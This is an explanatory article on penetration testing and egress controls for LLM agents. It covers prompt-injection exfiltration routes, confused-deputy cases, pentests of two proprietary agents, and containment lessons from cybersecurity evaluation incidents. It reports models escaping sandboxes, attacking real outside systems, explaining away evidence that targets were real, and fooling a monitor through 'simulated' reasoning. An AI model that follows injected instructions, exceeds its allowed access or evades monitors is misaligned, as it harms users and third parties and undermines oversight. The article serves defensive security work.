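# Testing the security of LLM agents through penetration tests and egress controls

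## What an LLM agent is and why its outbound traffic matters

A large language model (LLM) is a program that takes in text and produces text. An LLM agent is an LLM connected to tools. The model chooses an action, receives the result and continues until the task ends. Depending on the product, the tools let it run code, read and change files, fetch web pages or use online services such as email. OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, which write and run software on a developer's computer, are well-known examples.

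An attacker who can influence an agent can use its tools. Two practices address that risk. In a penetration test, authorized testers attack the system for a limited time and report the weaknesses they find. Egress controls restrict and log egress, the network traffic that leaves the system. These controls limit the damage from attacks the testers didn't think of, and a penetration test is the most direct way to learn whether the controls work.

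### One request, step by step

When a user gives an agent the address of a web page and asks for a summary, the request goes through the harness, the ordinary software between the user and the model. The harness builds the model's input, runs its tool calls and applies permissions. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes in detail how the Codex harness does this. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) similarly describes agents in general as software that repeatedly prompts a model, acts on the output and puts the results into the next prompt.

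The harness first assembles the input, which contains much more than the user's request. In Codex, it includes standing instructions, a list of available tools with descriptions, a message about file and network permissions, any instructions in the user's configuration files, the current working folder and, last, the request itself. Each message has a role that indicates how much weight it should have. The roles, from highest to lowest priority, are system, developer, user and assistant.

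The model can respond with a final message or with a tool call, which is a structured request that the harness run a command, fetch a page or use a service. Here it issues a call to fetch the page. The model has no network connection of its own and only produces text that names a tool and its arguments. The harness fetches the page, appends its text to the existing input and sends everything back to the model. This time the model writes a summary and makes no further tool call, so the loop ends and control returns to the user. A longer task repeats this loop, possibly hundreds of times, and the harness sends the earlier messages and tool calls along with each new request from the user.

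### Where untrusted text enters and where data leaves

Appending the page creates a risk because it puts text from a stranger's server in the same input as the developer's instructions and the user's request. If the page contains a sentence telling AI systems to do something else, perhaps in text that a human visitor would not see, the model may do it. Text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions is called a prompt injection. The injection is indirect when it arrives in content the agent reads, as here, and direct when it arrives in the user's own message. NIST points out that a third party carries out an indirect injection and that the user is often the victim.

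Besides web pages, untrusted text can reach an agent through a tool's output, a tool's description (which the model reads before using the tool), a message from another agent, or memory saved from an earlier session. *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (Jing, Hu and colleagues, 2026) surveys the research and sorts it by five boundaries, which separate the agent from its user, its tools, the execution of its actions, other agents, and the surrounding environment.

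*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025 by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains why the harness cannot simply label the page as data. SQL injection is an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers can prevent it by building queries that keep commands separate from stored values, because the database treats the two differently. A language model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) from all the text so far, and nothing in that process separates instructions from data. Developers can mark off outside text, train models to rank instructions by source and run detectors, but David C argues that these measures add a distinction the underlying technology lacks, and that prompt injection may never be fully eliminated.

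That argument about how models work is not a proof, and measured attack success rates have become low. *How we contain Claude across products*, an Anthropic engineering account from May 2026, reports that about 0.1% of single attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 4.7 on one prompt-injection benchmark. The success rate was around 5–6% after 100 adaptive attempts, in which the attacker adjusts to earlier failures, so an attacker who can keep trying still has a reasonable chance.

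The usual goal of attacks that use an agent's outbound traffic is exfiltration. *Exfiltration* (2025), a glossary entry from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), follows a NIST standard in defining it as the "unauthorized transfer of information from a system". The agent in the summary example already has what it needs to do this. A web address can carry data, so a tool that appears only to read pages can also send data. An injected instruction could direct the agent to open a private file and then request an address on the attacker's server that includes the file's contents. NIST lists this among the routes that researchers have demonstrated, along with forwarding a user's email and placing data in the address of an image that loads automatically on the user's screen.

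Several controls can break that chain. A sandbox limits which files, processes and networks a program can reach. If the agent's sandbox does not give it access to the private file, the agent cannot send it. An egress proxy is a server that outbound requests must pass through. It permits or refuses requests and logs them, commonly using an allowlist of permitted destinations. Under default-deny, it refuses requests to any other destination, even if the model follows the injected instructions. Some products also give the agent a web fetcher, a separate component that retrieves pages, so that the agent needs no general network access.

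These controls may not cover every tool an agent uses. Bolin notes that the Codex sandbox applies to the product's own shell tool but not to tools from MCP servers (programs that offer tools to an agent through a shared standard, the Model Context Protocol), which have to enforce their own limits. A user who has read that "the agent runs in a sandbox" could easily miss this.

### The confused deputy

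An LLM agent may pass every permission check while sending a private file to a stranger. This kind of failure is much older than language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a case at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. A compiler there, a program that translates source code, had permission to write in its own system directory so that it could keep usage statistics. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the company's billing file, which was in that directory. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system let it overwrite the billing records with debugging text.

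The code that wrote the output was correct when it was written, but Hardy argued that it became wrong when someone gave the compiler the extra permission. The compiler then had authority from two sources, its own and the user's, and no way to specify which it was using for which file. A program like this, which has legitimate authority and can be tricked into misusing it, is called a confused deputy. Hardy's remedy was the capability, a reference that both identifies a file and authorises its use, so that the compiler would write debugging output only with the permission the user had supplied.

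The agent summarising a page is in the compiler's position. It can read files and make requests because the user can. Whoever wrote the page can do neither on the user's machine, but gets both done if the agent follows the page's instructions. David C calls the LLM an "inherently confusable deputy" and doubts that any remedy as clean as Hardy's exists for it. David C advises relying on deterministic safeguards, which are ordinary code that constrains what the system can do whatever the model outputs. David C also passes on a rule from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that while a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. The rule would have stopped the attack above, but it would also rule out a lot of useful work, since people often want an agent to combine outside text with private files.

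The same trick can defeat egress controls. In a case that outside researchers reported to Anthropic, a malicious file in a user's folder contained hidden instructions and the attacker's access key. The agent, Claude Cowork, used that key to upload other files from the folder to the attacker's account on Anthropic's own file service. The proxy allowed the upload because Anthropic's servers were on the allowlist, which the product needs in order to work. Anthropic now treats an allowlist entry as granting a capability, because permitting a domain permits every function that someone can reach through it.

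### Three places for a defence

Anthropic groups its defences by whether they protect the environment, the model or the external content. Environment defences include sandboxes, virtual machines, file boundaries and egress controls. They set a hard limit on what the agent can reach, whether an attacker, a careless user or the model itself causes the unsafe behaviour. The model can be the cause, as Claude models have escaped a sandbox to complete a task.

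Defences in the model include training, standing instructions and classifiers that look for suspicious input or actions. They change what the agent tends to do but can still fail. The third group of defences covers the content the agent reads and the tools that supply that content. An organisation can inspect tool results before the model sees them, or give the agent read-only access to a database. Vetting a tool once is not enough, because a connector that passes every malware check can still deliver a poisoned document, and a tool that runs on someone else's server can change after the user has approved it.

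An internal exercise at Anthropic in February 2026 shows how much an agent's security can depend on its environment. A researcher sent an employee an email that looked like an ordinary request for help, with a prompt ready to paste into Claude Code. Among routine setup steps, the prompt asked the agent to read a file of cloud credentials and send the contents to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs. This was a direct injection, and the model's defences had little basis for stopping it because the instructions came from the user, whose wishes they were built to respect. The runs tested only one prompt, so they don't show how often such attacks succeed in general. But an egress control that blocked the outside address would have prevented all 24 leaks, as would a file boundary that kept the agent from reading the credentials.

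Outbound controls do less against other kinds of harm. NIST groups indirect prompt injection attacks by whether they target availability, integrity or privacy. An agent can delete a project or write a flaw into its code without making a connection that the controls forbid.

Many products have relied on a human check instead, in which the harness asks the user to approve each risky action. Claude Code began this way, requiring approval to write files, run commands and use the network. According to Anthropic, users approved about 93% of these prompts. Most of the actions were presumably harmless, so the figure alone does not show carelessness. But Anthropic also found that the more approvals users saw, the less they looked at each one, and they can easily miss a rare dangerous request that looks like all the others. The company then added a sandbox in which the agent could work without asking,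 and the number of prompts fell by 84%. It later gave some approvals to a classifier, which misses about 17% of the actions in which the agent oversteps its task, so Anthropic treats the classifier as one layer inside a sandbox and not as a substitute for it.

Even an attentive user may not see every instruction an agent reads. In *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems*, Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues (2026) found that formatting could hide instructions from the person approving a task while the agent still read them. They concluded that user approval "is not a reliable security boundary".

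### What a penetration test is

The standard definition of penetration testing comes from NIST's *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (Scarfone, Souppaya and colleagues, 2008), which defines it as security testing in which assessors imitate real attacks to find ways around the security features of an application, system or network. According to the guide, most such tests look for combinations of weaknesses that together give more access than any single one. NIST's glossary entry for *penetration testing* adds that assessors typically work "under specific constraints", such as limits on time and on what they may touch.

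The emphasis on combinations suits agents well. In the summary example, the theft succeeds only if the model follows the page's instructions, the harness runs the resulting calls, the private file is readable and the network lets the request out, so a tester checks all four conditions together.

A vulnerability scan would probably miss it. A scanner automatically compares the software on a system with a database of known weaknesses. It is quick, but Scarfone and colleagues warn that it raises many false alarms and cannot detect weaknesses that appear only in combination. It might report an outdated library in the agent's sandbox, but probably not a page fetcher, a file reader and a network connection that all work as designed.

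A model benchmark scores models on a fixed set of tasks, which makes them easier to compare. AgentDojo, a benchmark that NIST lists, measures how vulnerable agents are to hijacking by the data that tools return. The score does not reflect the file permissions or the allowlist in a particular company's installation.

An audit of controls, which Scarfone and colleagues call an examination, consists mainly of reading policies, architecture diagrams, configurations, firewall rules and logs. It hardly disturbs the system, and it is more likely than a test to find weaknesses in policy and configuration, because testers have little time and avoid techniques that could cause an outage. However, reading a firewall rule does not confirm that it blocks the traffic it is supposed to block. Scarfone and colleagues recommend combining audits with tests.

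Security tests of an agent need to cover the whole system. Xu, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM agents security duality*, observe that the model is a core component of an agent but not all of it, and that most security research still concentrates on the model. Reports from practice suggest that this focus misses many weaknesses. Eykholt and colleagues found weaknesses in the tools, containers and network restrictions of the products they tested. At Anthropic, established isolation software held up, but the company's own allowlist proxy failed. Anthropic also received three reports of flaws in Claude Code that let a project folder trigger code before the user had agreed to trust it. In the most direct case, the harness ran a command defined in the folder's settings file at startup, before the model had received any input, so no test of the model could have found the flaw.

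## Deciding what to test and keeping the test contained

Testers need limits even when the test covers a whole agent. Before they begin, the organisation commissioning the test writes down what they should try to reach, where the imagined attacker starts, what they may touch and when they must stop. It decides these in order because each decision narrows the ones after it. The limits also protect people outside the test, since an agent that follows a tester's malicious instruction will send a real email to a real person unless something stops it.

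### The assets and the attacker

Planning starts with the assets, meaning the things whose loss or corruption would do damage. For an agent, these usually include the data it can read, the credentials it holds and anything it can change. They may also include the machines that run it, which often serve other customers. Listing the assets helps testers define success. "Move a private file to a server outside the company" is a much better goal than "Make the model follow a hidden instruction", which a model could meet harmlessly by answering in French when told to. Testers can also check in a log whether the file was moved. Some goals should involve damage without a leak, such as getting the agent to write a flaw into the company's code.

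Testers next choose the attacker's starting position. An outsider can only post text where the agent will read it, for example on a web page or in a bug report. Almost anyone can do this, so a serious weakness that testers can reach from this position usually deserves to be fixed first. An ordinary user has an account and can instruct the agent directly. This position matters most on shared platforms, where one customer might reach another's data.

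An insider can change the code, the configuration or the agent's permissions. A test that gives the attacker this access shows how much damage one stolen employee account could do, but it also tends to produce trivial findings, since a person with permission to delete a database can delete it without the agent. Eykholt and colleagues avoided this problem in their work on a platform for building agents. They excluded users who simply publish a malicious agent and asked whether a user could break out of an agent into the platform itself.

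An agent can cause harm without an attacker's involvement. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), from NIST, the NSA (the US signals intelligence agency) and CISA (the US civilian cybersecurity agency), contains ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents. It defines a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant actions against its operator's policies or controls without direction from the operator or an attacker. A test's scope can cover such incidents by including an ordinary task that the agent cannot complete, so that testers can see whether it stays within its limits.

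### What the testers may touch and see

A test could cover the model, the harness, each tool, the sandbox, the network controls and any memory saved between sessions. A wide scope suits agents because attacks on them often combine several small weaknesses, but a narrow scope gives testers time to examine each part properly. *AGENTSEC09-BP04 Establish scoped and controlled testing environments for agent security assessments*, a guidance page from Amazon Web Services (AWS), recommends listing the agent endpoints, tools and data stores that are in scope, and what is explicitly excluded, before each assessment. Where several agents work together, AWS advises testing the links between them before the full chain, because errors in trust and delegation are easier to find there.

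Most agents depend on a model provider, and many also use a code host or tools that run on other companies' servers. The organisation cannot give permission to attack these services. Testers can replace them with mock versions, but the results then don't show whether the real services are secure, and the final report should list those services as untested.

The organisation must also decide how much the testers may see. In a black-box test they see only what an attacker in the chosen position would see, while in a white-box test they also receive the source code, configuration and logs. Black-box testing gives a more realistic idea of how long an outsider would need and whether the organisation's staff would notice. But a real attacker may have months, while the testers have perhaps two weeks and could spend much of that time working out things the developers could have told them at the start.

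Another reason to prefer white-box access when testing agents is that a tester without it often cannot tell why an attack failed. The model may have ignored the instruction, the harness may have refused the tool call, or the proxy may have blocked the request. If the model ignored the instruction, a different wording may work, but rewording won't get a request past a proxy that blocks its destination.

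Testers can get most of the benefit of both inside knowledge and an outsider's view by using everything they know to find a weakness, then recording whether the attack also works without that knowledge. When Eykholt and colleagues tested a coding assistant, they had the application code and an infrastructure diagram, but for prompt injection they assumed an attacker who could see only the assistant's outputs. They noted that the test did not require access to the code and diagram, which only sped up the analysis, and that a determined attacker could infer similar information from outside.

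### Where the test runs, when it stops and who approves it

The one advantage of testing in production is that it covers the actual settings an attacker would face. A copy may lack a forgotten firewall exception that an attacker would use. However, AWS warns that a production agent under attack may change real databases and message real users, and that the testers' malicious text may stay in its memory and affect later sessions with other people.

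For most tests, a separate copy of the agent is the better choice, provided it is built from the production configuration and has its own memory, tools and permissions. Testers can then run a harmless check in production, such as sending a request to a company-owned server that the proxy should block. If production allows a request that the copy blocked, the copy did not match production.

Stopping rules define when testers should pause without discussing it first. Sensible triggers include contact with any system outside the scope, the discovery of real personal data, a logging failure, and signs that a genuine attacker has already used the same weakness. The plan should also set an end date and a spending limit, since an agent in a loop can run up large bills. It should name a person who can halt the work whenever an agent is running, including at night.

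Authorisation comes last because the person who signs needs to know everything above. That person should have authority over the systems and be senior enough to accept the remaining risk. Written permission also protects the testers, whose actions would be a crime in most countries without it. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), Australia's cyber security agency, published *Securing AI testing environments* on 12 November 2026, mainly for the leaders who authorise and govern such work, including chief information security officers.

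The November guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) covers tests of AI models and agents for their cyber abilities or for use in cyber defence, especially where they can run code or use tools, credentials or networks. It applies only to test environments, so following it alone does not secure an agent in production. For production environments, ASD refers readers to a companion document, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which it wrote with agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom.

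### An invented example

In this invented example, a software company runs an agent on a public code repository, where anyone can post a bug report. When a maintainer labels a report, the agent reads the report, examines the code, runs the project's tests in a sandbox and proposes a change. The same agent serves the company's private repositories.

| Decision | Choice for the invented assistant | Reason |
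|---|---|---|
| Assets | Private source code; the agent's credential for the code host; the integrity of the public code; the machines that run the agent | The agent can read, use or change all of these |
| Attacker's starting position | First an outsider who can post issue reports, then an employee account that can edit the public repository | Anyone can be the outsider; the second round shows what a stolen account would add |
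| Components in scope | Model, harness, file and command tools, sandbox, egress proxy, the maintainer's approval step | A successful attack could pass through any of them |
| Exclusions | The code host's and model provider's own systems; real maintainers' accounts; attempts to overload the service | Other people own or depend on these |
| What testers see | Source code, configuration and logs, with a repeat of each finding from a new outside account | Saves time and still shows what an outsider could do |
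| Environment | A copy built from the production configuration, with a mock code host, invented repositories and empty memory | The agent can act freely without reaching real users |
| Stopping rules | Pause on any connection outside the test network, any real personal data or any loss of logs; end after ten working days | Each trigger suggests that the test has left its limits or that nobody can see whether it has |
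| Authorisation | The chief information security officer signs; the platform lead confirms isolation before each run | One named person is responsible for each decision |

This scope gives testers goals they can check. One is to write an issue report that causes a secret from a private repository to reach a server standing in for the attacker's. Another is to get a harmful change into the public code with a maintainer's approval. Real maintainers are out of scope, so a staff member has to play that role, and someone who knows about the test may read the reports more carefully than a busy maintainer would. To measure how often its own staff would miss hidden instructions, the company needs a separate exercise.

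### When isolation is assumed

Events at Anthropic in 2026 suggest that the platform lead's check may be the most useful entry in the table. The company was running capture-the-flag evaluations, which measure how well a model can attack computer systems. The model receives a fictional scenario and must break into a machine to find a hidden piece of text. As is normal for such evaluations, the models ran without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic applies to its public products.

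The models' prompts described the environment as a simulation with no internet access, but it was connected to the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes the misconfiguration, which neither company knew about, to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside firm that had built the environment. Claude models then gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. In the most serious case they reached a database with several hundred rows of production data, and in another a malicious package ran on 15 outside systems.

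Anthropic began looking for such cases on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had broken out of a test environment. It reviewed 141,006 runs. It stopped all its cyber evaluations on the first day and by the next day had identified the three incidents, which involved six runs. The earliest dated from April and had gone unnoticed for about three months. The two affected organisations that Anthropic managed to reach hadn't noticed anything either.

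Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the review's first search missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. In August, while gathering material for an independent investigation, the company found a fourth incident in those transcripts, which had gone undiscovered since January. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts, of which a first scan flagged 9.2 million for closer review, and found no other case of similar or worse severity.

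An isolation failure is hard to find from its consequences. Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, so someone who read 1,000 transcripts at random would have had roughly a 4% chance of seeing at least one of them. A connection attempt from inside the environment before the first run would probably have revealed the open path in seconds. Anthropic lists carefully validating every internet path first among the measures that could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely.

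In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment. It revised that view in September after further experiments, concluding that the models had also reasoned in a biased way, explaining away evidence that the systems were real, and had pursued their task recklessly. Anthropic still believes that proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents. But given the revised findings, anyone planning a test can't count on an agent to notice a mistake and stop. One model did stop after identifying a real company in its reasoning, but when researchers reran it from that point for up to ten actions, it backed off in only 5.5% of the reruns.

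The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had an incident in the same month, but according to its *Incident Report*, it had deliberately given the agents internet access. The agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs, beginning on 25 July. On 28 July, security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test system, and within an hour staff had ended every run and isolated the machines.

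AISI found the problem in about three days, compared with months for Anthropic, largely because AISI's security team was watching outbound traffic. AISI still criticizes its monitoring, which was general-purpose and raised the alarm only after the fact. It also says it had judged open internet access acceptable for earlier models and did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as the models improved.

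### Keeping the test contained

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) admits that the company had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. It sets out practices for every outside organisation that tests unreleased Claude models with reduced cyber safeguards. These practices do not apply to ordinary customers, and the evaluations they cover differ from a penetration test of a coding assistant, in which people attack the agent. But the containment problem is much the same because, as AWS puts it, "An agent under security test is an agent executing exploit attempts."

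The sandbox should have no internet access by default. Anthropic permits one outside connection, to the model's API, and wants the API keys kept outside the environment, where the agent cannot read them. Testers do not need the internet to show that data can leave, because a server inside the test network can stand in for the attacker's. At AISI, evaluation teams must now actively justify internet access.

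Someone then has to verify the isolation before every evaluation, since a correct setting may have changed since the last check. Anthropic also asks its partners to have the model look for weaknesses in the sandbox, first by analysing the configuration and then by trying to escape. The model is told to stop and report if it escapes. Staff supervise these tests closely, with no internet connection and ideally a second sandbox around the first.

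In one incident, the fictional target had the same name as a real company's website, so planners should check that invented names and addresses belong to nobody. They should also confirm that the agent can complete its task, because agents that face an impossible task often look for another way to do it. In the January incident, the model had accidentally made its own target unreachable.

The prompt should state which targets, actions and networks are in scope. None of the prompts in the four incidents did. Anthropic now asks for instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of claims about the environment ("You do not have internet access"), which may be false.

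Instructions help, but their effect fades as the agent keeps working. Anthropic's researchers replayed moments just before one model's harmful actions and inserted a reminder to touch only the systems named in the task. The model stopped in 90% of replays when the reminder came last in its context, 55% when one turn of its own activity followed the reminder, and 40% when three turns did. It never stopped without a reminder. These results come from one model in one incident, although Anthropic saw the same pattern in the two others it studied closely. They support ASD's warning against relying solely on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards.

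Planting fake secrets limits the damage if containment fails and provides evidence of leaks. Testers put invented customer records and useless keys where real ones would be, each containing a unique string. If a string appears on the test server standing in for the attacker's, the testers know that data has left and which file it came from. The fakes need to be convincing because obvious ones make a test easier to recognise, and an agent that recognises a test may behave differently than it would in production. In Anthropic's later simulations, two newer Claude models took severely harmful actions only when their reasoning described the environment as simulated.

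Any working credentials in the test should expire quickly. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) recommends short-lived credentials that operators can easily revoke. ASD (2026) also added controls to its Information Security Manual to favor short-lived credentials over permanent ones and prohibit sharing credentials between testing and production. AWS warns that test credentials could end up in logs or in the report of findings, where an expired key would be of little use to anyone who found it.

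While the test runs, a monitor should follow the agent's reasoning, actions and network activity, and end the run if it goes out of scope. But the agent's reasoning can mislead the monitor. When Anthropic tried one of its existing monitors on the incident with the malicious package, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the model's reasoning described everything as simulated. The monitor flagged about 50% when the reasoning was removed. Organisations therefore need to test their monitors too, and NIST, NSA and CISA make this one of their ten practices.

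Finally, operators must be able to shut everything down, and ASD lists testing the emergency procedure among its key actions. The January incident shows why such testing matters. The model recognised that its task had become impossible and issued a command to abort, but the command failed because Anthropic's harness was misconfigured. The run continued and the model attacked outside systems, although it tried to give up seven more times.

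A shutdown rehearsal should cover both the agent's own way of ending a task and the operators' controls. The operators stop the agent and any processes it has started, cut the network connection, revoke the credentials, and then check that nothing is still running. They should time the rehearsal and run it with the staff who will be on duty during the test.

NIST, NSA and CISA advise verifying and strengthening containment after a real shutdown, before any agent resumes work. This can take a while. AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after the July incident. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute could resume most evaluation work only around the beginning of October, after tightening its internet controls, introducing real-time monitoring and reassessing how it designs evaluations.

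## Carrying out the penetration test

Once the organisation has approved the scope and someone has checked the isolation, the testers list what the agent can do and find every route by which an outsider's text reaches it. They then try to make that text change one of the agent's actions, and trace what that action reaches on the machine and the network. *AI security testing*, a continually updated guide from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), describes this work for agents in particular. OWASP is a non-profit that publishes free security advice.

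### Tools, privileges and inputs

The list of tools should record what each tool can do and whose permissions it uses. OWASP's *Agentic AI* (2025), a guide to threats against agents, warns that an agent can inherit more permissions than it needs from a user's session or from a service account, which is an account used by software. Service accounts often lack the oversight given to personal accounts, so misuse is easier to miss.

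Agents can also combine tools in ways their developers did not expect. For example, an agent might read customer records with one tool and post them in a reply with another. Testers should look closely at any pair of tools in which one can read private data and the other can send data out.

Next, testers try every route by which outside text can enter, as OWASP advises. They trace each route from its source to the model, then send test text along it. For the invented company's coding agent, they post the text in a bug report on the mock code host from an outside account. Pasting it straight into the model's prompt would be quicker, but would bypass any filters along the route and so test a weaker system than the real one.

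Some agents search a store of documents and read whatever the search returns. Testers of these agents should first check that the search returns their planted document. Otherwise an attack may fail because the agent never saw the text, and the testers could wrongly conclude that the model resisted it.

Testers should also confirm that each control works in ordinary use before they attack it. If the proxy blocks no requests during that check, it is misconfigured, and they can report this without spending time on sophisticated attacks.

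### Changing an action

OWASP suggests pairing every attack with an automatic check of whether the input text changed what the agent did. For instance, if hidden text in a support ticket asks for a database password, the check looks for a call to the password tool followed by any tool call that sends data outside. This usually works better than reading the agent's reply, since an agent can describe its actions wrongly.

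Testers should test single messages and long conversations separately, because limits that hold on the first turn may fail by the tenth. They should also make tools return errors, leave tasks half finished and fill the model's context window, which is the maximum amount of text it can process at once. They should run every attack several times, because the same input can produce different actions.

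A person who approves the agent's actions is also part of the system. If the scope of the test permits, testers can check whether urgent wording, confusing detail or a large number of requests leads reviewers to approve actions they would normally refuse.

In one very useful test, the testers bypass the model by writing a forbidden tool call themselves and sending it directly to the code that should reject it. If the code accepts the call, only the model's judgment was preventing the action, and an instruction in the system prompt does not count as enforcement. The result does not depend on how a prompt is worded or on luck, and it still holds if the company changes models.

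### Following the action

If the agent runs a command it should have refused, the testers check which files and credentials the command can read, whether internal services respond to it, whether it can connect to an outside server, and whether anything it writes is still there in the next session.

Much of the work is conventional penetration testing, which OWASP recommends doing alongside attacks on the model. An MCP server, for example, may have an ordinary web flaw such as SQL injection. Testers should also check that an agent under attack cannot suppress or change its own logs.

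Examining the host and network is worthwhile even if the model resisted every injection, because the next attacker may be better at fooling it. Testers can start a process inside the sandbox themselves and see what it can reach. Their findings will still apply if a later injection succeeds.

### Evidence and the report

For each successful attack, the testers keep the exact input, the tool calls, the file changes and the network logs, along with the versions of the model, prompts, tools and permissions. OWASP wants each finding to include steps for reproducing it and how often it occurred, because a single pass or fail means little for a system that behaves differently from run to run. Few people should have a copy of the full report, because it explains how to repeat the attacks on the company.

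OWASP prioritizes findings where the agent can do a lot without human involvement, where the effect lasts into later sessions or spreads to other agents, and where nobody can undo the result. A severe outcome still matters even if it was rare in testing.

The report should also list what nobody tested. OWASP advises agreeing on minimum coverage in advance and treating any gap as a finding. Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025), in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, provide a convenient checklist of ten risk classes:

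- goal hijacking
- tool misuse
- abuse of identity and privilege
- supply-chain weaknesses
- unexpected code execution
- poisoned memory or context
- insecure communication between agents
- cascading failures
- exploitation of people's trust in an agent
- rogue agents

A team that has tried only prompt injection can use the list to see how much it has left out. But the list is based on expert judgment and known incidents and does not give frequencies, so a company still has to work out which classes matter most for its own agent.

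Some teams let a model write up the results. In *Agentic Security*, Noumi, Nowshin and colleagues (2026) describe how this went wrong on Inspectra, their automated testing platform. By the final section of one report, Inspectra was confidently describing files it had never opened, because its context window had filled up and the early evidence had dropped out. In their remedy, each stage stores its evidence outside the conversation and passes on only a short summary. Even then, a person should check every finding against the stored logs.

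### Two proprietary agents

Most research on agent security has used open-source agents, because companies rarely show outsiders how their products work inside. In 2025, Eykholt and colleagues at IBM Research had inside access for penetration tests of two proprietary agents, which they do not name. They wanted to know whether proprietary agents, which go through stricter coding standards and reviews, avoid the weaknesses known from open-source ones.

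One product was an assistant for GitHub, a website where developers store and discuss code. It worked on issues, which are bug reports and requests that users post. When a developer added a special tag to an issue, the assistant received the issue's text, all the comments and a copy of the code. One or more agents looked for the cause and suggested a remedy, and a judging step picked one answer and posted it as a comment. If the developer also wanted code edits, other agents wrote them and a judge model chose a version for the developer to review. The assistant used open-source models that the company hosted itself.

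The testers considered two types of attacker. A contributor could read the code and post issues but couldn't change anything, and had to wait for an owner to apply the tag. An owner could also put malicious content in the code itself. The attackers' possible goals were to plant a flaw in someone else's repository, steal private code or take over the machines that ran the assistant. The testers had white-box access and worked on an isolated pre-production copy.

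A contributor's access was enough to do serious damage. The assistant checked each error report against its copy of the code, but when the two disagreed, it often treated the report as correct. An attacker could therefore report an invented error and get the assistant to change its copy to match, and the altered code then influenced the fix it proposed. The original code changed only if a developer accepted that fix. The assistant also posted detailed feedback when an attack failed, so attackers could practise on their own repositories before trying a more valuable one.

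The machines behind the assistant were also exposed. The assistant could run commands from an approved list, but some of the approved programs had little-known features that could start other programs. The testers used these features to run their own code in the assistant's container, an isolated environment that normally shares its host's operating-system kernel. They then opened a connection from the container to an outside server and used it to control the container. This let them reach internal cloud storage that held copies of subscribed repositories. A malicious bug report could therefore expose code from other projects once an owner had tagged it.

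The other product was a platform where customers of an AI service built chatbot agents from ready-made tools and published the agents at a public address. The attacker here was a customer. The riskiest tools were a Python interpreter and a builder for custom tools, which both ran arbitrary code on the company's machines. When the testers asked for code that would give them remote control, the model identified it as potentially unsafe but wrote and ran it anyway. The tool builder also had a debugging interface that ran code without involving the model, so a refusal would not have protected the platform.

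The platform's container had no restrictions on outbound traffic and little filtering of the requests that programs make to the operating system. It still held certificates, the addresses of internal services and other system data that could help an attacker get further into the company's network. Its storage also outlasted individual sessions, so one customer might be able to read files another had left behind. Eykholt and colleagues do not report reading another customer's data or using what they found in the container to break into more systems.

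### Why the existing safeguards failed

Afterwards, Eykholt and colleagues asked the development teams what security measures they had relied on. The GitHub assistant's team had relied on the user's approval. In its view, a developer who tagged an issue was "consenting to any and all actions performed by the agent". But formatting could hide instructions from that developer. The developer also applied the tag before the assistant had chosen any actions, so there was nothing specific to approve.

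The approved list of commands had a different flaw. The filter compared the text of a command with fixed patterns, but the danger depended on what the command could do. The developers had based the list on commands that agents often used in benchmarks, but a useful command is not necessarily safe. A command that matched the list also skipped the check for forbidden commands. The developers could block the features that the testers used, but common programs have many others, and an agent that writes its own code can combine them in ways that nobody thought to list. A more lasting fix is to limit what every process can do, whichever command started it.

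The developers had also trusted their existing cloud platform, which hosted ordinary applications and had monitoring for unusual behaviour. An ordinary application performs a fixed set of functions, but an agent can write and run new code in response to a stranger's post. The monitoring did not flag the agents' malicious actions because they came from trusted internal services rather than outside addresses. The systems also did not always log the agents' reasoning and tool results, which makes it harder to work out why an agent misbehaved.

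The developers of the agent-building platform had kept restrictions to a minimum because they saw it as a playground. They assumed that customers would add safeguards before using their agents in production. Those safeguards could protect a customer's finished agent, but not the company's own machines, which were already running customers' code.

Eykholt and colleagues recommend sandboxing, finer access control, checks on inputs and outputs, and better logging. Access should depend on the current task, the user and the sensitivity of the data, because a fixed role gives an agent the same permissions regardless of what it has just read.

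Their results come from one team's tests of two products that were not randomly chosen, so they do not show how common these weaknesses are. The team promptly reported the weaknesses to those responsible for the products but published no severity scores. It also published no retest, so readers can't tell whether the fixes worked. Still, both products had serious weaknesses despite strict development and review, so a buyer should not treat a vendor's internal review as a substitute for a penetration test.

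### OpenClaw in February 2026

To see whether agent security had improved since those tests, Eykholt and colleagues reviewed the February 2026 design and code of OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that people control through messaging apps such as iMessage and Telegram. They chose it partly because companies often copy or build on popular open-source agents. However, a review of one such agent is only indirect evidence about proprietary products.

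OpenClaw's developers had added several protections. Users needed permission to address the assistant in a group chat, many tools could run in containers, and a malware scanner checked add-ons. The developers also listed formal verification (mathematical proof that software meets a specification) for several components, but the repository containing that work was no longer available, so its details remain unknown.

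The permission rules were hard to use because they could apply to the whole installation, one agent, one session or one tool, and the order of precedence was complicated. A user could easily write a rule that did not do what they intended, and an audit might miss the mistake because the rule was valid.

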